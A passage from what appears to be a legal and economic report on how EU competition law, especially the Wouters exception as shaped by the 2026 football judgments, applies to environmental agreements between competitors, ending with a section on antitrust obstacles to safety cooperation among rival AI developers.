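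The Court's reasoning would also cover the five paint makers, since they too would be making an agreement between undertakings. But the Court concluded more narrowly that the exception applies when an association of undertakings and its members "coordinate amongst themselves". The league's president had attended the clubs' meeting, and the league appeared to have endorsed the pact, whereas no association would be involved if the paint makers acted alone.

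Competitors could easily set up an association, or ask an existing trade association to approve their plan. It would be odd if that changed the result, since form is not supposed to matter. But the Portuguese league was running a competition long before the clubs made their pact, and a later court could treat that role as the reason the exception was available. Paragraph 95 is compatible with both readings, and the choice between them determines whether ordinary competitors can use the exception.

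### When a good aim is neutral for competition

The Portuguese court has to decide whether the pact was a restriction by object before it can consider the exception. The Court of Justice compared the pact to an agreement to share sources of supply, because the clubs were dividing up the available players instead of competing for them. It held that the pact counts as a restriction by object unless a specific examination of its content, context and aims gives clear reasons why it should not.

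The circumstances in football at the time may explain the pact. A league works only if its clubs are reasonably well matched, and nobody knew when the season would end. Many players' contracts were due to expire on 30 June 2020. Richer clubs could have hired their opponents' players before the last matches, strengthening themselves and weakening their rivals. The pact restricted competition to hire players, but it may have protected competition on the pitch, and the Portuguese court could take both into account.

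In paragraph 87 the Court added that the position is "fundamentally different" where an agreement has both an anticompetitive aim and a legitimate aim that is neutral for competition. If the clubs had agreed not to hire each other's players so that fewer families moved house during the pandemic, their public health aim would have been legitimate. But it would not have made football more competitive, so it could not have offset the restriction in the same way. The object test measures how harmful an agreement is to competition, and other kinds of benefit do not reduce that harm.

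Environmental aims will usually be neutral in this sense. Cleaner rivers do not give paint buyers a wider choice or lower prices. This makes it harder to rely on the passage in the Commission's Guidelines, published six months before *Superleague*, under which a sustainability aim may cast doubt on whether an agreement restricts competition by object. If the passage means that a sincere environmental aim can outweigh a serious restriction, it is inconsistent with *CD Tondela*.

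The judgments can still be read more modestly, because the Court calls legitimate aims "not decisive", which is weaker than "irrelevant". An aim can help to explain what an agreement does. If the paint makers agree on a solvent and nothing else, their concern for rivers is a plausible reason for the agreement that does not depend on raising profits. This concern supports the conclusion that the agreement is not a disguised cartel, but that conclusion rests mainly on the agreement's terms.

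Some environmental agreements also help competition. The port operators whose plan the Commission cleared in 2025 wanted common specifications for electric vehicles, which now use incompatible chargers. Common specifications could let more manufacturers compete for the same customers. An aim like this is much closer to the one the Court accepted in *CD Tondela*, so firms with such an aim should plead it as well as the environmental benefit.

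Firms cannot defend their agreement at this stage by citing its actual effects. In Chillin'Competition's *The hack-trick of football judgments and Article 101(1) TFEU (I)* (2026), Pablo Ibáñez Colomo welcomes the Court's refusal to classify agreements by their form alone, but stresses that examining an agreement's context is different from assessing its effects. The paint makers could point out that firms can easily convert their factories to the new solvent. They could rely on evidence that prices hardly rose after the switch only later, in the analysis of effects.

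### Rules without public authority

The Court removed two other supposed limits on 9 July 2026, in *ROGON and Others* (2026). The German football federation's rules on the use of players' agents required agents to register and accept the federation's jurisdiction. Agents could take no commission on the transfer of a minor, and an agent who helped bring a player to a club could not take a share of the fee when the club later sold him. The rules were addressed to clubs and players, but they cost the agents money, and the agents were not members of the federation.

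The German court that referred the case noted that the exception had so far covered only rules made by professional bodies to which the law had given regulatory powers, and rules made by sports bodies about their internal affairs. The rules on agents fitted neither description, since the German government confirmed that the legislature had not expressly authorised the federation to make them.

The Court replied that an association acts as a public authority, outside Article 101, if a State expressly gives it regulatory power, requires it to act in the general public interest and keeps effective control. Such an association does not need the Wouters exception. The exception exists for associations that lack this power and act as associations of undertakings.

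This weakens one of the main arguments against the paint makers. Little and colleagues had inferred that *Wouters* depended on the responsibility that Dutch law gave the Bar, and the paint makers have no comparable responsibility for rivers. After *ROGON*, the lack of a public mandate is not enough to exclude them from the exception. A week later the Court took the same approach to FIFA. White & Case's *Three football cases before the CJEU* points out that no public authority had ever asked FIFA to regulate agents.

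As for the agents, the Court found nothing in the three-part test that confines it to rules affecting only an association's own members. Sports federations may need to adopt rules that affect the whole "ecosystem which they regulate and control". The Court also recalled that it had been willing to apply the exception to minimum fees set by professional organisations, even though clients outside those organisations had to pay them.

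By the same logic, the paint makers' agreement could still fall within the exception even if it hurt the manufacturer of the old solvent or the people who buy paint. The comparison with professional fees is limited, though, because fixing a minimum price is a typical restriction by object, so the exception will often be unavailable to professional bodies. The Court was also describing an ecosystem that a federation already regulates. Clubs, players and agents have to cooperate to some extent to hold matches, whereas paint makers can sell paint without cooperating at all.

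Batchelor, Terra and colleagues (2026) go further than the judgments in *European Court of Justice Marks Pathway for Sports Associations’ Governance of Ancillary Services*. They conclude that rules on outsiders are not restrictions by object if a sports body intends them to maintain sporting standards or competitive balance. In *ROGON*, the Court said only that an effect on outsiders does not by itself make a rule a restriction by object. It left the classification to the German court, and under *Superleague* a good intention does not decide that classification.

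### Economic aims do not count

In *RRC Sports*, decided on 16 July 2026, the Court considered FIFA's own rules for agents. The rules capped an agent's fee at a percentage of the transfer fee or the player's pay, restricted the representation of several parties in the same transfer, and controlled when agents could approach a player who already had an agent. Two agents had asked a court in Mainz to stop FIFA from applying the rules.

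According to White & Case, the Court of Justice held that FIFA's cap on agents' fees is not a restriction by object, because it does not set a rigid ceiling or prevent agents from competing on price and quality. The cap does look like price-fixing, and Slaughter and May recount that an English arbitration tribunal took this view of similar rules in 2023, calling them purely economic measures with no real link to fairness on the pitch. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears disputes in international sport, rejected a challenge to FIFA's rules the same year.

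Two other rules were restrictions by object at least in part. Under one, an agent could lose money still owed for an earlier transfer if the player moved again, even if the agent had nothing to do with the new move. The other let agents approach a player with an exclusive agent only in the last two months of that agent's contract, while the existing agent could negotiate a new contract at any time.

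The Court then limited the aims that can qualify for the exception. Its *Monthly case law digest July 2026* (2026) explains that a purely economic aim is not a legitimate objective in the public interest. Rules may also have economic reasons if they ultimately serve a non-economic aim, but whoever relies on that aim must prove it. FIFA could not justify its rules as a correction of anomalies in the market for agents. It could rely on ethical standards and the protection of inexperienced players, if the Mainz court found that the rules really pursued those aims.

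This affects how firms should argue for an environmental agreement. The paint makers would have to argue that their aim is to protect the rivers. The first-mover problem, the usual explanation for their agreement, is an economic problem, and solving it is not by itself a public-interest aim. They could use it only to show why they need to switch together to protect the rivers.

In the same judgment, the Court accepted that correcting a market failure can, in principle, produce efficiency gains, the first condition for exemption under Article 101(3). This may help environmental agreements, because economists treat pollution as a standard example of a market failure. But the Court referred to "economic efficiency gains", which is narrower than Advocate General Emiliou's proposal to count non-economic benefits. Users must also still receive a fair share of the benefits. The paint makers might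 meet the first condition more easily and still fail because their buyers lose €7 million a year.

### How strict the test has become

The wording in *ROGON* requires that no milder measure would work as well and that the harm to competition is not disproportionate, which is stricter than the deference the Court showed the Dutch Bar in 2002. *RRC Sports* gives some idea of how the Court applies it. FIFA said its two-month rule gave players a clear period in which to choose an agent. The Court rejected this because existing agents were exempt, so FIFA was not pursuing the aim coherently. It also thought FIFA went too far in disclosing details of every transaction in which an agent took part, since anonymous totals would have been enough. White & Case report that the Court was more favourable to the fee cap and the limits on representing several parties, which seemed suitable for their aims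 and not obviously disproportionate. The German court still has to check whether something milder would work as well.

The parties do not always have to justify every clause separately. In *ROGON* the Court held that a court should examine together the provisions that pursue a distinct aim or produce a distinct effect, rather than separate them artificially. The paint makers' promise to let an inspector test their paint would stand or fall with the phase-out it helps to enforce. A clause that divided customers among the firms would have a different effect, so they could not use the phase-out to justify it.

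The Court did not find that the exception applies in any of its three 2026 judgments. They are preliminary rulings, in which the Court explains EU law to a national court that then decides the dispute. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on *RRC Sports*, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-209/23* (2026), the explanation also binds other national courts facing a similar issue. Macfarlanes' *ROGON, RRC Sports and the football ecosystem* describes the cases as a gradual extension of the exception, which seems right in the sense that more parties may now try to use it. Slaughter and May similarly see more room for the exception than *Superleague* seemed to leave, but no "blank cheque".

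### A shared standard and a phase-out

The following assessments apply the football cases to environmental agreements, which the Court has not done. In the first example, the five paint makers write a common standard for paint that is safe for rivers and create a label for it. Each firm decides which of its paints, if any, will meet the standard, and other firms may use the label. No firm has to withdraw a product or give up control of its prices. The agreement is very unlikely to be a restriction by object, and it probably has no appreciable harmful effect on competition, so the firms do not need the exception. It may also do little for the rivers, because a firm that switches to safer paint alone can still lose sales.

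A product phase-out would solve that problem. Suppose, as before, that the five firms agree to stop selling paint with the old solvent from 2028 but still set their own prices. An authority could argue that they are limiting production, which the Treaty gives as an example of a forbidden agreement. The firms could reply that they will make as much paint as before, with a different solvent, and will compete for the same customers. In *CD Tondela* the Court looked for a "manifest anticompetitive rationale", and this phase-out does not obviously have one. A court would probably then examine its effects and find that buyers had lost a cheaper product, so the firms would need to rely on either Article 101(3) or the *Wouters* exception.

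If a court allowed ordinary competitors to use the exception, protecting rivers should qualify as a non-economic aim. The firms would have to pursue that aim consistently. If they phased out the solvent in tins for households but kept it in the drums they sell to builders, a court might ask why the phase-out did not cover builders' paint, much as the Court asked why FIFA's rule did not apply to existing agents.

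The firms would probably find necessity the hardest condition to prove. They would need evidence that a label or separate decisions by each firm would not clean the rivers as effectively. Slaughter and May advise sports bodies to record the aim of a new rule and why less restrictive measures would not have worked, and the same advice suits paint makers. If the firms had tried a label for two years without much success, that would be useful evidence. If two of the five had already switched on their own and kept their customers, the firms would find it difficult to argue that the agreement was necessary.

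Finally, the court would compare the loss of the old paint with the benefit to the rivers. The firms would still compete on price, colour and durability, so the agreement would not eliminate all competition. The Court has not explained how much weight a judge should give an environmental benefit, or whether it matters that buyers are not compensated for their loss.

### A capacity cut

An agreement to close factories is much harder to defend, as *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008) shows. The Irish beef industry could process far more cattle than it needed to. The Irish government and the industry jointly requested a study, which recommended reducing the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, and a government task force reached similar conclusions. The ten largest processors, with about 93% of the market, then drew up a plan to remove about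 25% of capacity.

The firms that stayed in business would pay the others to leave. Those leaving would take their plants out of use, keep the land out of beef processing for five years and not compete in Ireland for two years. The remaining firms would fund the payments through a levy of €2 for each animal up to their usual volume and €11 for each one above it. A firm that usually slaughtered 100,000 cattle would pay €200,000. If it took on another 10,000, it would pay €110,000 more, so the levy would discourage it from growing.

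The processors argued that the plan was meant to make the industry more efficient, and that the stayers could still set their own prices and output. An Irish court had agreed in 2006 that the plan was outside the prohibition. The Court of Justice held that it restricted competition by object. Each firm has to decide its own policy on the market, and these firms had replaced the pressure to compete with a shared plan for some of them to leave. Their wish to deal with a crisis in the industry could matter only under the exemption, not under what is now Article 101(1). The time limits did not change the result. The European Commission (2008) welcomed the judgment as confirmation that agreements between competitors to restrict capacity or production are hardcore restrictions, its term for the most serious kind.

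If the paint makers agreed to close a quarter of their factories so that less solvent reached the rivers, the Court would very likely treat their agreement as it treated the Irish beef processors' plan. Their motive would be better than the processors' wish for higher profits, but it would be neutral for competition. *CD Tondela* requires a court to look at the context of any agreement, and the Irish plan included payments and a levy that a simple closure would not. Still, limits on production capacity are among the most harmful restrictions, and the Court allows a shorter examination of context for these. The Dutch coal plan has the same difficulty, so it could be justified only under Article 101(3), and ACM rejected it under that provision.

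Whether an agreement is a phase-out or a capacity cut depends on details that the firms control. The table below shows how adding a single term to the phase-out could change the analysis.

| Term added to the phase-out | Probable consequence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm converts its factories and may expand them | Less likely to be a restriction by object | The firms do not limit capacity, which *CD Tondela* lists among the most harmful restrictions |
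| The firms scrap their old equipment and promise not to replace it | Probably a restriction by object | *Beef Industry*, where the plan took plants out of use |
| Each firm adds €1 to the price of a tin | Restriction by object | Price-fixing between competitors |
| Shops must stop buying from paint makers outside the agreement | Probably a restriction by object | *CD Tondela* mentions agreements that exclude competitors from the market |
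| The agreement ends after three years | Does not rescue a restriction by object, but may help to show proportionality if the agreement is not one | *Beef Industry* on time limits |
| An independent laboratory checks compliance and publishes only totals | Easier to justify as necessary | *RRC Sports*, as White & Case describe it, on anonymous data |

### What the Court has not decided

The Court has held that the exception does not require formal rules, a public mandate or effects that stay within an association. All three points favour the paint makers. But in these cases, only sports bodies and parties acting together with them have been able to invoke it. The Court has not said whether rivals who organise only their own sales can do the same.

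No judgment published up to August 2026 appears to apply the exception to an environmental agreement between ordinary commercial rivals. The law firms that analysed *ROGON* and *RRC Sports* that summer wrote about what the judgments mean for sports bodies. Lawyers for the paint makers could quote the statement in *ROGON* that the ban does not cover "every agreement between undertakings" that restricts their freedom. Their opponents could answer that the Court has used this statement only for organisations that regulate an activity.

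The question will be settled only if rivals sign an agreement such as the phase-out, somebody challenges it and, probably, a national court refers the case to the Court of Justice. National courts have referred so many football cases partly because agents and clubs had a lot of money at stake and were willing to sue, whereas a person who pays an extra euro for a tin of paint has much less reason to do so.

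## Would firms use a wider exception to protect the public or themselves?

If the Court of Justice let ordinary competitors use the *Wouters* exception, the effect on the environment would depend on which agreements they made. The five paint makers agreed to do more for the rivers than any of them would have done alone. But firms that mainly want profits may prefer to agree to do less, and the Commission has twice fined carmakers for agreements of roughly this kind.

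### Why an agreement can make products less green

Schinkel and Spiegel set out the economic argument in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production* (2017), using a model of two firms whose products are similar but not identical. Each firm first decides how much to invest in making its product more sustainable, then sees what the other has invested and decides how much to produce. The firms' only reason to invest is that buyers will pay more for a more sustainable product.

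The price of the first firm's product is *p*₁ = *a* + *v*₁ − *q*₁ − *γq*₂, where *v*₁ is the product's sustainability, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the quantities the two firms produce, and *a* is the basic strength of demand. The number *γ* lies between 0 and 1, and is higher the more easily buyers can replace one product with the other. One more unit of sustainability adds 1 to what buyers will pay. Reaching sustainability level *v* costs *rv*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

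A greener product sells better, and the rival responds by producing less. A firm that decides alone gains from both effects. If the two firms decide together, each also counts the other's lost profit, so both invest less. They still compete on output afterwards, but they sell less because their products are less attractive. Let *A* be the strength of demand minus the cost of producing one unit. Each product's sustainability is then 4*A*/[*r*(2 − *γ*)(2 + *γ*)² − 4] under competition. It is always lower when the firms agree on investment, at 2*A*/[*r*(2 + *γ*)² − 2].

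Agreeing on output has the opposite effect. The firms no longer compete away the profit from a better product, and the one with the greener product gets to produce more under the agreement. Both therefore invest more in making their products greener than they would under full competition.

The table below applies the model's formulas to an invented case in which *A* is 100, *r* is 1 and *γ* is 0.5. The buyers' gain is what the products are worth to them minus what they pay.

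| What the firms decide together | Sustainability of each product | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74 | 70 | 2,098 | 7,301 |
| Investment only | 47 | 59 | 2,353 | 5,190 |
| Output only | 100 | 67 | 1,667 | 6,667 |
| Investment and output | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 3,750 |

The firms earn more if they agree on investment, although their products become much less green. An agreement on output would make the products greener, but the firms would not want it because they would earn less than under competition. With other numbers, an output agreement can also leave buyers better off if investment is cheap and the products are close substitutes (*γ* above about 0.56). But Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren extend the model in *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare* and find that output agreements are unprofitable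 for the firms whenever the agreements benefit consumers.

Competition does not produce an ideal result either. In the invented case, it leads to a sustainability level of 74, but 200 would be best for the firms and their buyers together.

Schinkel and Spiegel also consider what happens if an authority requires that buyers end up no worse off, as the Commission does under Article 101(3). Firms that agree on investment then have to go back up to 74, so the agreement achieves nothing. The *Wouters* exception has no such condition. A court would have to catch the problem when it tested whether the agreement was suitable and necessary, and to do that it would need to know what competition would have produced. If the products stood at 30 today, an agreement to reach 47 would look like an improvement, even though competition would have brought them to 74.

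### What firms and governments might do with more freedom

Firms can also justify a price increase more easily if an authority counts benefits to people other than buyers. Schinkel objected in a presentation for CEPR (2022), a network of economists, that firms then have to offer less sustainability in return, and Schinkel (2023) makes the same point.

The paint makers' buyers pay €10 million a year for cleaner rivers worth €30 million to everyone. If all of that benefit counts, the firms could raise the price of every tin by €1 but switch only a third of the tins. The cleaner rivers would then be worth €10 million, and the firms could claim that the benefit equalled what buyers paid. A careful judge would ask why they had not switched the rest, but would need good information about costs to know whether their answer was honest.

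Firms have already used environmental arguments to defend agreements that also benefited them. Schinkel and Spiegel recount that Dutch shrimp fishermen argued on appeal in 2003 that limiting their catch promoted methods less damaging to the seabed. The limits would presumably also have kept shrimp prices up. The fishermen lost, and in 2011 ACM's predecessor welcomed plans for better fishing methods but thought an agreement between competitors unnecessary. The association for the Friesian horse breed had more success when it sued members who had exceeded the breeding quotas for their stallions. A court accepted that the quotas prevented inbreeding, though the authority later asked the association to find a less restrictive way to prevent it.

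Governments may misuse the exception too. Schinkel and Treuren warn in *Green Antitrust* that looser rules would give public authorities "further excuses" not to regulate. A minister who does not want to ban a solvent could point to the paint makers' agreement, even if it covered only a third of their tins. The economic model does not test this prediction about politics. But the prediction weakens the argument that firms should act because governments do not, since the firms' action may be one reason governments continue to do nothing.

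### Does competition make firms cleaner in practice?

Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, studied the patents of 7,060 firms in the car sector, comparing 1998–2002 with 2008–2012. They counted patents on electric cars, hydrogen cars and related technologies such as batteries as clean, and patents on combustion engines as dirty. They used surveys in 25 countries to measure how willing people were to pay for environmental protection. To estimate how much these attitudes mattered to each firm, they gave more weight to countries where it had filed more of its earlier patents, since firms tend to seek patent protection where they expect to sell.

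They measured competition by firms' mark-ups, which are lower where competition is stronger. A patent can raise its owner's mark-up, so they estimated the competition each firm faced from firms outside its narrow branch of industry.

When a firm's exposure to green attitudes rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), its clean patents grew about 16% more than its dirty ones. Where competition was one standard deviation stronger than average, the same rise in exposure produced a 20% difference. Competition had no statistically significant effect of its own once Aghion and colleagues included all their controls. Their explanation is that firms want to escape price competition. A carmaker can charge more for a cleaner car, but only if drivers care about pollution. In their theoretical model, clean innovation falls to zero if buyers are indifferent to pollution,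 however strong the competition.

This supports Schinkel and Spiegel where buyers value greener products. But Aghion and colleagues compared stronger and weaker competition, not firms with and without an environmental agreement, so they did not directly test Schinkel and Spiegel's main claim. Clean innovation also may not reduce pollution, because competition makes cars cheaper and people may drive more of them. Aghion and colleagues add that earlier studies of how competition affects firms' social responsibility had mixed results.

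Public policy may matter more than competition or attitudes. The share of clean patents rose by 35 percentage points between the two periods. Aghion and colleagues estimate that fuel prices, which include tax and had doubled, account for 20.2 points of that rise, while changes in attitudes and competition together lowered the share by 1.1 points.

### Two agreements to do less

Marco Colino (2024), in *Antitrust's Environmental Footprint*, points out that ordinary enforcement can help the environment, for example when an authority punishes companies for colluding to hold back green innovation. The European Commission did this in July 2021. Diesel cars can clean nitrogen oxides from their exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue, which the driver has to refill. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could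 travel between refills, and exchanged information about average consumption, according to a letter from the Commission's competition department (*Case AT.40178*, 2021).

The Commission considered the conduct capable by its very nature of limiting technical development, in particular cleaning beyond what the law required. The carmakers all had to meet the legal limit, and their agreement reduced the pressure to do better. La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules* reports fines of €502 million for Volkswagen and about €373 million for BMW. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

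BMW admitted taking part in the agreement but disputes that this made its cars worse. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, it maintains that its tanks were well above the agreed sizes, that most of its vehicles had two tanks, and that the Commission recognised this. If so, the agreement may have done less damage than one might infer from the fines, though the Commission did not have to prove any damage.

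The second case concerned the recycling of old cars. On 1 April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association, ACEA, a total of about €458 million. Mercedes-Benz was not fined because it had revealed the cartel, according to Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million*. Recycling Magazine reports that the carmakers had agreed not to pay the firms that dismantle old cars, on the grounds that recycling was already profitable enough. They had also agreed not to promote how much of a car could be recycled, or how much recycled material new cars contained.

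The British competition authority, the CMA, reached similar findings in a parallel case. In *Car industry settles competition law case*, the CMA explains that cars had to be at least 85% recyclable, and that the manufacturers agreed not to advertise recyclability above that minimum. All except Renault also agreed not to tell customers what percentage of recycled material their vehicles contained.

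The advertising agreement is especially relevant to the first-mover problem because it was meant to stop consumers from considering recycling when they chose a car. That could relieve the companies of pressure to do more than the law required. If it had worked, a survey would have found that buyers cared little about recycling, and a carmaker could have cited that survey as proof that it would lose money by going first. A court should therefore ask whether buyers are indifferent because the industry has kept them uninformed.

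The cases show that large companies sometimes see environmental performance as a cost they can reduce together, but they don't show how firms would behave under a wider exception. The carmakers did not submit these plans to an authority as environmental agreements, and firms that ask a court to approve an agreement have to explain it in public. The carmakers may not avoid the cost of recycling for much longer. The European Parliament's *Circular economy* describes a deal on new EU rules that would make manufacturers pay for collecting and treating old cars, starting three years after the rules take effect.

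### When buyers will not pay

The case for environmental agreements is strongest where buyers do not receive the benefit. In *Sustainability agreements and antitrust*, Dolmans (2021) answers the objection that such agreements tax buyers for the benefit of other people. Dolmans thinks this is backwards, because producers and consumers already impose costs on others that the price leaves out, and the first-mover problem discourages any supplier from reducing them alone. Holmes (2024), in *Competition Policy*, similarly thinks competition both helps and hinders the green transition.

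Schinkel and Spiegel leave non-buyers out of their model. They argue that including them would only strengthen the case against agreements on investment, since investment is lowest under those agreements. This follows if buyers are willing to pay for at least part of the improvement. If buyers will pay nothing, as may be true of a solvent that pollutes a river its buyers don't use, the firms in the model invest nothing whether or not they compete, so an agreement would not deprive the public of any investment.

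But the same assumption makes it harder to explain why the firms would sign. If customers will not pay for a cleaner solvent, switching together is less costly for each firm than switching alone, but it may still reduce profits. The paint makers would need another reason, such as conscience, pressure from campaigners or fear of a stricter law. Schinkel and Treuren argue in *Green Antitrust* that even firms with an intrinsic motive have stronger incentives to become sustainable when they compete. This seriously challenges the idea that good intentions are enough, but it does not show that no industry ever gets stuck. Schinkel's own test allows for this possibility, since it depends on whether an agreement would move an industry to a greener state and whether the industry needs the agreement to stay there.

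The best-known agreement that raised a standard was about washing machines. In October 1997 CECED, the European association of household appliance manufacturers, notified the Commission of an agreement among most of its members. According to vLex, these manufacturers together had more than 95% of the EU market and agreed to stop making or importing the least efficient machines, those in energy categories D to G. EU law already required labels showing these categories, but the least efficient machines were still on sale.

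The Commission approved the agreement in January 2000. Schinkel and Spiegel report that it did so because buyers would save electricity and water and because the environmental benefits outweighed the possible harm to competition. Manufacturers still competed on price, washing performance and brand. The exemption ran only to the end of 2001. Nearly all European manufacturers of dishwashers and electric water heaters then made similar agreements. The European Commission (2001) finished examining these in November 2001, and Schinkel and Spiegel note that it exempted them as well.

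CECED shows that competitors that together hold almost the whole market can agree to withdraw their least efficient machines without fixing prices. It is a weaker argument for a wider *Wouters* exception, because the buyers themselves benefited and the Commission could approve the agreement under what is now Article 101(3). The approval also does not show how quickly the inefficient machines would have disappeared without an agreement. In the Dutch chicken case, companies exceeded their proposed joint standard after the authority rejected it.

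### Floors and ceilings

The washing machine makers agreed on a minimum that every firm had to meet but could exceed. The carmakers' agreements, by contrast, discouraged each firm from doing more, or from telling customers that it had. The Commission's competition department made much the same distinction in the car-emissions case. It saw no reason to pursue the carmakers' joint minimum quality requirements for parts of the exhaust-cleaning systems, partly because each company remained free to set stricter ones.

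The distinction also qualifies Schinkel and Spiegel's result. In their model, firms that agree on investment fix its exact level, which is both a floor and a ceiling. Suppose the two firms in the invented case agreed only on a floor of 47. Each would earn more by investing above it, and both would invest 74, as they would without an agreement. A floor of 90 would increase the buyers' gain from 7,301 to 8,664, but each firm's profit would fall from 2,098 to 1,726. (Schinkel and Spiegel did not calculate these results, which apply their formulas to a new case.) A floor therefore does not harm buyers in this model, but firms that care only about profit would not agree to one high enough to raise investment.

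They might agree to one if each firm's efforts also helped its rivals. Customers may hear that paint has become cleaner without remembering which company changed its solvent. A firm that invests alone then shares the reward with its competitors, so it invests too little. Schinkel and Spiegel let *s* stand for the effect of a firm's investment on demand for its rival's product, as a fraction of the effect on demand for its own. If *s* is greater than *γ*/2, an agreement on investment makes products greener than competition does. In the invented case, *s* has to be above a quarter. Firms that rely on this argument should have evidence that customers judge the industry as a whole.

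A minimum standard can become a maximum if the firms also agree that none of them will exceed it. In the British recycling case, the law set a minimum of 85% and the manufacturers agreed not to advertise anything higher. If courts follow the Commission in treating such a maximum as a restriction by object, widening the *Wouters* exception to cover ordinary competitors would not legalise the worst agreements, provided that courts could recognise them. Courts would find it harder to recognise a minimum that firms had deliberately set too low, because it would look like a modest improvement. Such a minimum may also lead a government not to legislate.

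A common standard is more likely to help buyers if it is open to outsiders. The Commission's competition department did not object when the carmakers standardised the opening through which drivers refill AdBlue, because any bottle and any pump would then fit. But if the paint makers keep their recipe for a cleaner paint secret and persuade shops to stock only paint that meets the standard, they have used protecting the rivers as a reason to exclude other firms.

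Outside monitoring can show whether firms are keeping their promises. In the CECED case the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers acted as notary, and the association reported to the Commission every year from 2000 to 2003, according to the EESC (2004), an EU advisory body. A trade association is a poor substitute for an outside monitor because it can help firms collude, as ACEA did by organising numerous meetings and contacts between the carmakers in the recycling cartel.

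Who receives the results also matters, because a cartel needs monitoring as much as an honest agreement does. If an inspector publishes the five paint makers' total solvent use, everyone can see whether it is falling. Telling each firm exactly what the other four are doing would also help the firms make sure that none of them cuts its solvent use more than the rest.

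## What has been said about competition law and AI safety cooperation?

Rival AI developers already cooperate on safety in a few ways, but several say competition law keeps them from doing more. Hua and Belfield studied the problem under EU law in 2021. Much of the later debate has been about the United States, where the antitrust agencies asked for comments on cooperation between competitors in February 2026 and senators proposed an exemption for AI companies in July.

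### What rival developers already do together

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body for the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. It has a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement under which firms share information. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) found very few public details of how the sharing works. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* adds that neither Elon Musk's AI company nor any start-up is a member.

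In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for unsafe behaviour. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that they tested only publicly released models, and suggests that they may have feared attention from regulators if they shared unreleased ones. But a company has other reasons to keep an unreleased model from a competitor, such as protecting trade secrets.

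On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's company and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the results. A company can do all of this alone, but the signatories also promised to cooperate by meeting regularly and establishing standards and best practices for AI safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally" binding.

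Developers have also talked publicly about slowing down. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Anthropic had already written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown and for an exemption from the usual ban on competitors working together. None of these statements commits a company to stop.

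### What developers say the law prevents

In 2024 Anthropic told a US government agency that regulators should explain which kinds of safety coordination US antitrust law already permits. A Google executive endorsed the Senate bill in a statement published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say off the record that their own lawyers' caution is a central reason the companies don't cooperate more.

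The most specific evidence comes from Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, who testified about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of someone else's model and so copies many of its abilities. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed information about Chinese companies doing this on a large scale. To recognise and stop it, American developers would need to pool what they know about suspicious accounts and networks. Meserole said that antitrust law had made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing ways to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed countering it at all.

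This is good evidence that competition law, or lawyers' fear of it, prevented a conversation, but it is weaker evidence about safety work in general. Distillation is a real security problem because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but it also helps competitors catch up, so developers have a commercial reason to stop it. Meserole also represents the companies concerned, and the Just Security writers had advised the sponsors of the bill they support. They accept that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep companies apart, and they mention no safety plan that an authority has blocked.

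Such evidence will always be hard to find, because a plan that a company drops on its lawyers' advice usually stays private, as with the Dutch authority's informal opinions.

Just Security also describes a hypothetical case that closely resembles the first-mover problem. A US executive order asks developers to let the government examine a new frontier model for 30 days before its release. Several companies might be willing to allow 90 days, but one that did so alone could reach the market two months after its rivals. If they all agreed on 90 days, none would fall behind the others, but they would have agreed to delay their products.

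AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (September 2026) describes a private antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. The accusation does not prove that they agreed to anything, but it makes the fear of litigation easier to understand. A company considering a joint delay now has to think about lawsuits from its own customers as well as action by the authorities.

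### The main study of EU law

In their 2021 article, Hua and Belfield examined fourteen kinds of cooperation and suggested how companies could reduce the legal risk of each. They divided the fourteen into long-term strategies, for a time when AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and ways of building trust that companies could start using immediately.

Two of the fourteen are long-term strategies. The first is the Assist Clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The second is the Windfall Clause, under which companies would commit in advance to share out extraordinary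 profits from AI. Hua and Belfield accept that a company might have to give up a great deal of profit or even effectively shut down, and think that the extreme risks of advanced AI can justify this.

The nearer-term strategies include mutual monitoring, exchanging information and setting common standards. Hua and Belfield think such cooperation can benefit every participant, and they give the sharing of safety incidents and industry safety benchmarks as examples. A developer that learns how a rival's model failed can look for the same fault in its own model without knowing the rival's prices or launch dates.

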